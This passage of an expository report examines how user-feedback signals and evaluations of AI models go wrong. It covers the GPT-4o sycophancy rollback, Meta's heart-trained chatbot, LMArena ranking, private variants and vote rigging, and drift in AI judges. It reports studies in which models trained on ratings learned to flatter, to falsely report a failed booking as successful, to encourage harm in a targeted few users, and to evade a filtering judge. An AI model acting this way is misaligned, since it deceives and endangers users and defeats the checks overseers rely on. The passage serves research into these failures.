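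The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this was widespread. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The update was also meant to improve the model's default personality, which carries its own risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Retraining the April model without the thumbs signal would help separate these causes, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a test.

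### The release checks

The offline evaluations were sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The new model generally did well on them, but none of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Yet the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

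The tests did not measure flattery. Such a coverage gap can do little harm for years if nothing in training rewards the fault that the tests miss. But once users' approval became part of the reward, training encouraged flattery, and no test score fell when the model flattered more.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a reckless business plan is neither malicious nor obviously in danger, so the evaluations would probably miss excessive praise for the plan.

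Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, reported a clearer warning. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the team responsible for the model's tone found the candidate, known internally as HH, too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

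The last check was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' doubts. It later said this was "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the same investigation, also reports that OpenAI overruled the tone team because of the A/B results.

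### An A/B test that shared the training signal's bias

The decision to launch is easier to understand given how much evidence seemed to favour it. According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, OpenAI could check hundreds of signals before a release. Most of them looked strong and a few people were uneasy, but signals that share a bias can all be wrong together.

Suppose a user's approval of a reply equals its true quality plus half its flattery. If training on approval lowers quality by 1 point and raises flattery by 4, approval rises by 1. An A/B test that measures only approval will show this rise but not the fall in quality, and testing more users will only make the estimate of the rise more precise.

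The A/B test could reveal that the reward model was wrong about what users like, but not that it was a mistake to treat what users like as a measure of quality. Tracking users for longer may not help either. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but The Decoder reports that HH had won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

### Training on hearts

Engineers at Meta deliberately ran a similar process and published the results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users can attach a heart to a reply from Meta's chatbot, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. The engineers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts.

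They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
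| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said it at every turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 280 more per million replies, while about 21,000 more replies per million contained a goodbye.

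The version with the worst habits scored highest on hearts in the A/B test. The engineers noticed the problem because they also had a helpfulness score based on expert annotators' preferences, and because they read the replies. They thought the middle version struck a better balance. The reward model had correctly predicted that hearts would increase, so the problem was what hearts measure.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

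Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model could learn from user ratings in more dangerous situations (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had new conversations with these users in each round of training.

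In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training.

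Not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint. Paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

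Ordinary checks easily miss behaviour this selective. If 2% of users get harmful replies, a tester who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none of them. Scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little even when all users rewarded harm, and when only 2% did, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

The researchers' remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The judge was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

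The main limitation is that the researchers decided, through their prompts, what the simulated users would reward. The experiments show that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users. They don't show how common such users are or that this happened with GPT-4o.

Ratings from real users give some support to the concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, and to those where they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their own values, often with signs of regret. Users can mark down a harm only if they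 notice it. The ratings cover whole conversations that users chose to rate, so they can't show which replies earned the approval.

The same researchers tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers barely changed the share of harmful replies. If OpenAI's primary signal had been this neutral, it would have done little to offset the thumbs data. OpenAI's account implies that its signal was a stronger restraint.

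### How far human preferences are to blame

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether people prefer agreeable answers in three collections of human choices. In all three, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which used paid workers, 8.6 in votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Many of the largest gaps occurred where the user was right.

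The collections disagreed most on replies to users who made invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by 2.3. Whether human feedback rewards flattery therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge, and a thumbs button records only whether the user liked the reply.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that models are already sycophantic before preference training. They tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Models that had learned from example answers but had not yet had preference training scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

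This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. The open models learned from prepared datasets, not from a live product's ratings, and OpenAI was explaining why one version of a model was worse than the last. Some of the early rise in sycophancy may also be ordinary politeness. One model's score on the ELEPHANT benchmark went from 41% to 77% when it learned from example answers, but *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy.

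### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. By OpenAI's own measure, an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65–80%.

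Sycophancy scores have improved too. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, has a page titled *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* that lists 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. Another Wizwand page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, and measuring it in live use fills that gap.

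Evidence from 2026 is less encouraging about AI models in general. In November, Gubailovsky reported in the Russian magazine TechInsider on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger. A low average rate of sycophancy can also hide much higher rates on some topics. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

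A single sycophancy score is also a weak basis for approving a release. syco-bench has four tests, including whether a model sides with the user in an argument and whether it plays along with delusions, and results on one are a poor guide to results on another. AI judges also have trouble classifying some replies. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, reports judge disagreement of 14.1% for GPT-5.2 and 9.3% for Claude 4.5, mostly over replies that mixed sympathy, hedging and correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader checks whether the user's claim is valid before classifying the reply. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

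## LMArena: a ranking built from accumulating votes

LMArena is a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It asks people to compare two models' answers to the same prompt, instead of collecting thumbs-up ratings, and ranks the models by the results. It is an accumulating evaluator because every new vote can change the ranking.

A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Because visitors write the prompts, there is no answer key for a model to memorise. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) attribute the site's popularity to this openness, at a time when multiple-choice tests no longer reflected how people used chatbots.

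### From votes to ratings

Plain win rates would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, but on the scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1,513, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 14-point gap gives Carbon a 52% chance of beating Neon, since $1/(1 + 10^{-14/400}) \approx 0.52$. Against a model in 18th place, with 1,490 points, Carbon's chance is still only about 55%.

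A program finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable under the formula. If there were only two models and one had won 60 votes out of 100, the best-fitting gap would be $400 \log_{10}(60/40)$, or about 70 points. A tie counts as half a win for each side. With hundreds of models, each rating also depends on the opponents' ratings, so a win over a model counts for less if that model later loses to weak ones.

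The models in places 7 to 10 that week were within two points of each other. Distinguishing a two-point lead from a tie, at two standard errors, would take about 120,000 votes between the two models, or equivalent evidence from their matches against other models. Arena, the company that now runs the site, therefore lists each model's place with a rank spread, the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error.

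Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) was enough. The top two models were almost tied, which the ranking didn't show. The result doesn't mean that chance often changes the leader, because the search picked out the most influential votes.

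### Private variants

Singh and colleagues examined records of two million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on LMArena. They also sampled the live site in early 2025 for unreleased models under code names, and found 27 from Meta and 10 from Google. A provider could test many variants under code names, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

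The two sides disagree about how much this raises scores. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, though elsewhere they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is roughly what luck alone would give the best of 50 equally good variants. It estimated that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

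Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the live site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped, but a provider who can choose which result to publish benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

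New votes will correct a lucky score, but not one that a variant earned by suiting voters' tastes. If visitors liked its chatty tone during testing, later visitors will probably like it too. Arena argued that helping companies find their best model is good, which is true to the extent that votes measure quality. Willison objected that Arena's first public response didn't address the main point, which was that unpublished scores encourage companies to game the ranking and deprive everyone else of useful information.

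In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick, a model in the Llama 4 family, rose to second place on LMArena, as 404 Media recounted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The entry turned out to be an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, not the model it had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and tightened its rules. Nobody needed to fake a vote for the ranking to mislead, because visitors really had preferred a version that the public was not getting.

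### Training on voters' tastes

Each comparison also gives the models' providers a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7% and fully open-source models 8.9%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the study of leaving many of them out, but the study's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points lower.

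To measure how much training on LMArena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from LMArena. They tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site's users. On ArenaHard, an AI judge compared that version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

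| LMArena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. New prompts prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn what kinds of questions visitors ask and what kinds of answers win. The prompts aren't always new either, since 7.3% of those Cohere received through the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

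Arena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show a gain on LMArena. ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with LMArena's, but that figure might not hold for a model trained specifically on such prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the data help a model do better on this kind of test, but only weak evidence of how many places the model would gain on LMArena.

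### Votes meant to move the ranking

Anyone can vote, including people who want a particular model to win. Researchers have tested the effect on stored votes to avoid corrupting the real ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's place. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that moving a high-ranked model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving it by up to four places rarely takes more than 5,000. Models with fewer votes are easier to move. Moving four places took 3,127 votes for the model in fifth place, but only 381 for the lowest-ranked model in the study.

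In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found larger effects with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They simulated dishonest votes, prompts chosen to suit one model, and extra entries that hurt its rivals. Each method could lift a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and all three together by as many as 45. Votes between two other models also helped, because a model's place depends on its rivals' ratings. Choosing prompts can work even when every vote is honest, since supporters of a model that is unusually good at Korean can write their prompts in Korean.

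The largest gains required up to 10% of all votes in the data to be dishonest, though less than 2% was enough to gain two or three places. Visitors to the real site have cast more than 82 million votes across all its rankings, according to Arena, so an established model would be much harder to move. A new model is more exposed because it can enter the ranking with as few as 1,000 votes. Manipulators must also go through many comparisons that don't include their model, which gives LMArena a chance to detect them. Since September 2025, LMArena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

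### Style control

Honest voters have biases too. They may prefer a long answer with headings and bullet points to a short one that is just as good. Style control estimates this preference from the votes and subtracts it, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's rating before conversion to the chess scale, and $s$ measures the style of its answer, such as its length or the amount of formatting. The program estimates $\gamma$ together with the ratings. Suppose it estimates from the votes that doubling an answer's length adds 25 points, whichever model wrote it. A model that always writes twice as much as its rivals then loses the 25 points it had gained from length.

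The correction covers only the features someone chose to measure. Flattery and confident errors can still affect the ratings unless they occur with length or formatting. Style control can also remove deserved credit, because some long answers win by being more complete. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that this effect was different for web searches and went back to the ordinary formula as the default for its search ranking.

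In July 2026, Arena measured factual accuracy, which style control does not adjust for. AI agents checked more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons and found that 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. A model's accuracy was only weakly related to its popularity with voters, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted for more. Visitors can now switch to a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but the default ranking did not change. The checks add some outside evidence of accuracy that votes lack, though AI agents can make mistakes and can check only claims that are verifiable online.

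### When voters and prompts change

A model can do worse on LMArena because the model has changed, its rivals have improved, visitors ask different questions or voters have become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separated these causes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by studying only models whose versions never changed, which worked much like an anchor set. They had 1,260,967 votes on these models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

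For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1% over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the trend. Individual voters, identified by their network addresses, became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been. The most likely reason is that better models had raised people's expectations. But the records don't include the text of the prompts, so Chen and colleagues can't rule out that questions became harder in ways their measures didn't capture.

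The ranking was much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A stricter voter rejects more answers but can still tell which of two is better, so LMArena's ratings are fairly well protected against rising standards. If users rated answers with a thumbs-up button instead, an unchanged chatbot could steadily lose approval as their standards rose.

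Changes in the prompts are a bigger threat to the ranking, because models are good at different things. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian would have gained from this without improving. A model retired before the change would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. On LMArena itself, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, but only 47 were officially listed as retired.

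Arena can also change the mix of prompts. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary conversations with a single model, where prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often involve coding. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the formula, as it does for style control.

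### The rules in 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that LMArena has annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations, and LMArena's *New Product* lists AI labs among the intended customers. LMArena therefore has a financial interest in pleasing companies it also ranks, whether or not this affects any scores.

LMArena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw the models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on hiding scores and a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the policy contains neither. Some things have improved. A model tested anonymously before release now has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in, and retired models go on a public list. A company that puts a model on LMArena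 before its official release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

Since 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company has also ranked models with reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences. Arena suggests using them to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. This is much faster than collecting votes, but it is best-of-n selection with a learned proxy, which Gao and colleagues found could lower true quality when n was too large. Human voters may not catch the problem afterwards, because the reward models were trained on the same kind of votes.

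## Replacing the judge: when the same work gets a different score

Chen and colleagues found that LMArena's voters became stricter over many months, but an AI judge can change overnight, when a different model starts applying the same rubric, prompt and pass mark. The team using the judge may upgrade it, or the provider may withdraw the model or update it without changing its name. Partway through the essay-scoring study *LLM Judges as Raters*, a provider reclassified one of the 12 judges as a legacy model and began refusing requests. Choosing a dated version isn't a complete safeguard. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that a fixed model name can't rule out an unannounced change unless the provider also returns a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind each reply.

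*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. It used a fixed set of 348 research proposals drawn from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already scored the proposals and confirmed their faults. Zhang and Yang compared three pairs of adjacent model versions: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could keep exact copies that no provider could alter. They preregistered their tests, fixing the prompts and analysis for each stage before they saw any of its scores.

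### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of the proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w$ contains the weights of those criteria, and $b$ is a constant. The function $g$ converts the total into a score on the judge's scale. Upgrading the judge can change $b$, $w$ or $g$, and each change needs a different repair.

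In this made-up example, the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, and the pass mark is 6.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 7 |

If $b$ rises by 1, every score rises by 1. C now passes, although it is no better than before. The order stays the same, and subtracting 1 from the new scores restores the old ones.

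Swapping the two weights moves A from first place to last. No formula can convert old scores into new ones, because proposals with equal old scores can get different new ones. For example, a proposal with 8 for soundness and 2 for novelty got 6.2 from the old judge, the same as B, but the new judge gives it 3.8 and B 7.8. The team has to either rescore its old work with the new judge or keep the old judge.

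If $g$ becomes almost flat, the new judge loses resolution. It may still assess the three proposals differently from one another, but its totals fall in such a narrow range that all three come out as 7. Adjusting the scores can't recover the differences, so Zhang and Yang advise against using the new judge unless a different prompt or setting restores them.

### What three upgrades did

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 |
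|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| The same, when one version scores twice (old, new) | 24%, 29% | 24%, 11% | 38%, 3% |
| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement of a version with itself (old, new) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |

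Newer judges were not generally stricter. Qwen became about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, and Gemma's small shift towards strictness could be due to chance. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, a bigger problem that its average doesn't show.

A judge's ranking also varies when one version scores the same work twice, because language models choose their words partly at random. Much of the 37% change in Qwen's top 30% is therefore noise. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrade accounts for 12 percentage points of the change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates don't match the table because they come from an analysis in which the total changes were between 34% and 52%. Mistral's 59% is probably the least dependable figure, because when nearly all proposals have the same score, the tie-breaking rule determines which of them reach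 the top 30%. That rule also explains why the new Mistral changed only 3% of its selection when it scored twice.

Rank agreement is a better guide. It is measured here by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In all three pairs, the two versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself.

The new Mistral could still tell good proposals from bad ones. It wrote a specific justification for each, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version didn't. It failed when turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in the scores, though they still varied much less than the old version's. On 48 pieces of code, the same upgrade made the judge more lenient, but the scores didn't collapse and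 the most common one made up only 31% of the total, so testing the new version only on code would not have revealed the problem.

Gemma's average score shifted little, but its scores moved a lot in both directions. The new version scored the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the highest-rated ones 0.43 higher. Using a wider range of scores could produce this pattern without changing the order of the proposals, so the fall in rank agreement is better evidence that the order changed. The new order may also be better, because Gemma 4's scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that switched to it would get a better judge but could no longer compare new scores with old ones.

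### Why identical facts did not close the gap

Giving the older and newer versions of a judge the same information did not measurably bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang had another model extract five or six plain facts from each proposal, such as its method and its test data, and gave the same list to both versions of Qwen and Gemma. The gap narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a narrowing of more than about 0.14. The gap should have narrowed more if the scores differed because the newer version has more knowledge and detects things that the older one misses.

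The researchers also tried placebo lists of true statements about the field that weren't specific to the proposal. These narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, so any effect of the real facts seems to come from adding a list to the prompt, whatever it contains.

Zhang and Yang conclude that the upgrades changed how the judges turn information into a score. In terms of the formula, shared facts can bring the assessments $z(x)$ closer together, but the versions still differ in $w$, $b$ or $g$. For instance, Qwen 3.6 named more defects per proposal than Qwen 3.5 but still gave more favourable verdicts. But the assessments probably changed too. When Gemma's or Mistral's score changed by at least a point, the old and new versions had usually cited different defects.

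The lists were also a weak remedy, because they covered only about 5% of the faults reviewers had confirmed. A list of actual defects covered 29%. That list seemed to help with Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. Lists written by experts might do better.

### Newer judges are not always better

A team might accept a break in its scores if each upgrade made the judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels in four datasets: LLMBar's 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges; 894 pairs on a broad range of subjects; 1,997 comparisons from Chatbot Arena; and 200 technical-support examples. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax.

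Only the increase from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it, and on the three datasets of paired answers, the releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

Two judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on many pairs. If each judges 80% of pairs correctly, they can disagree on up to 40%, because they may make their mistakes on different pairs. A team that checks only accuracy could miss a large change in which answers win.

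More accurate judges were less biased, but none was free of bias. On LLMBar, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen's verdicts and 14.7% of the latest MiniMax's. The rate of bias towards answers with harmless padding was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen and about 13% for the MiniMax models. Asking the same judge several times barely helps, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Taking the majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

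### Where changing the judge matters less

Changing the judge makes little difference to some evaluations. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded nine models' answers to cybersecurity tests after GPT-5.4 had graded them. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts and ranked the models almost identically. Many such questions have definite answers, so a judge has little to decide.

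Yes/no checklists also seem to help. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' research ability, compared judges from DeepSeek and Qwen on 9,874 checklist verdicts. They agreed on 93%, but most verdicts were passes, which makes agreement more likely. The Qwen judge passed 648 (37%) of the 1,764 items that the DeepSeek judge marked as failed. Even so, changing the judge had little effect on the ranking of the agents' models.

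Disagreements between judges about single answers can cancel out in a ranking of models, which averages over many answers, but not in a ranking of individual proposals like Zhang and Yang's. Changing the judge also affects scores more than rankings. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test built from real office work, found that capable judges broadly agreed on which systems were strong or weak but used different parts of the scale, and it advises against mixing their scores on one leaderboard. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that keeps adding models, deals with this by labelling old scores with the version of the judge panel that gave them.

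Keeping the old judge indefinitely avoids a break in the scores, but *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on one generation of models' answers had trouble grading those of later models.

### Did the judge change, or the product?

Suppose the lamp shop's average score falls from eight to seven in a week. The replies may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. If the shop guesses the wrong cause, it will either waste time repairing a good reply model or leave its customers with a bad one.

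*Who Drifted* uses an anchor set, a group of replies that people graded before monitoring began, to tell a change in the judge from a change in the work it scores. The replies and their human grades stay fixed, so only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and those grades. The test works the same way whether that change comes from a new model, a new prompt or lessons that the judge has stored.

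The hard part is deciding when a shift is too large to be luck. A team that checks after every new score has many chances to mistake luck for a real change. In the study's simulations, an ordinary statistical test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

An e-process avoids this problem, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains it as a betting game. A gambler starts with one dollar and, before each anchor's new score comes in, bets that the judge has become more lenient. The odds are fair if the judge hasn't changed, so in that case the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 dollars, however long the game lasts. If the gambler does reach 100 dollars, the judge has probably changed.

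In a simplified form, each anchor multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda\,(d - d_0)$$

where $d$ is the judge's score minus the human grade, $d_0$ is the average of that difference at the start, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses in advance. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the judge has become more lenient by 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the money by about 1.1, and 49 anchors are enough to pass 100 dollars. Noisy scores make it take longer. Another gambler bets that the judge has become stricter. In one of the study's datasets, each answer had five ratings, which made ten bets in all. Requiring 100 dollars for an alarm therefore kept the total chance of a false alarm at 10% or less.

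A separate e-process tests for a fall in the product's own scores. If the anchors trigger an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product's alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. If they trigger no alarm by then, it attributes the change to the product.

The study tested this on AI answers with human ratings, using 200 anchors and re-scoring one of them for every five new answers. When the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 more answers. With 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 new answers, it detected the change in only four runs.

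A stricter judge is a harder test of the method because its lower scores make the product look worse. When the judge was told to grade more strictly, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 57 of 60 runs if it waited up to 300 items for the anchors' alarm, and in 50 of 60 runs if it waited up to 50 items. Too few anchors can lead to the wrong conclusion. With the smaller anchor set and a larger, simulated change in the judge, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product's alarm came long before the anchors'.

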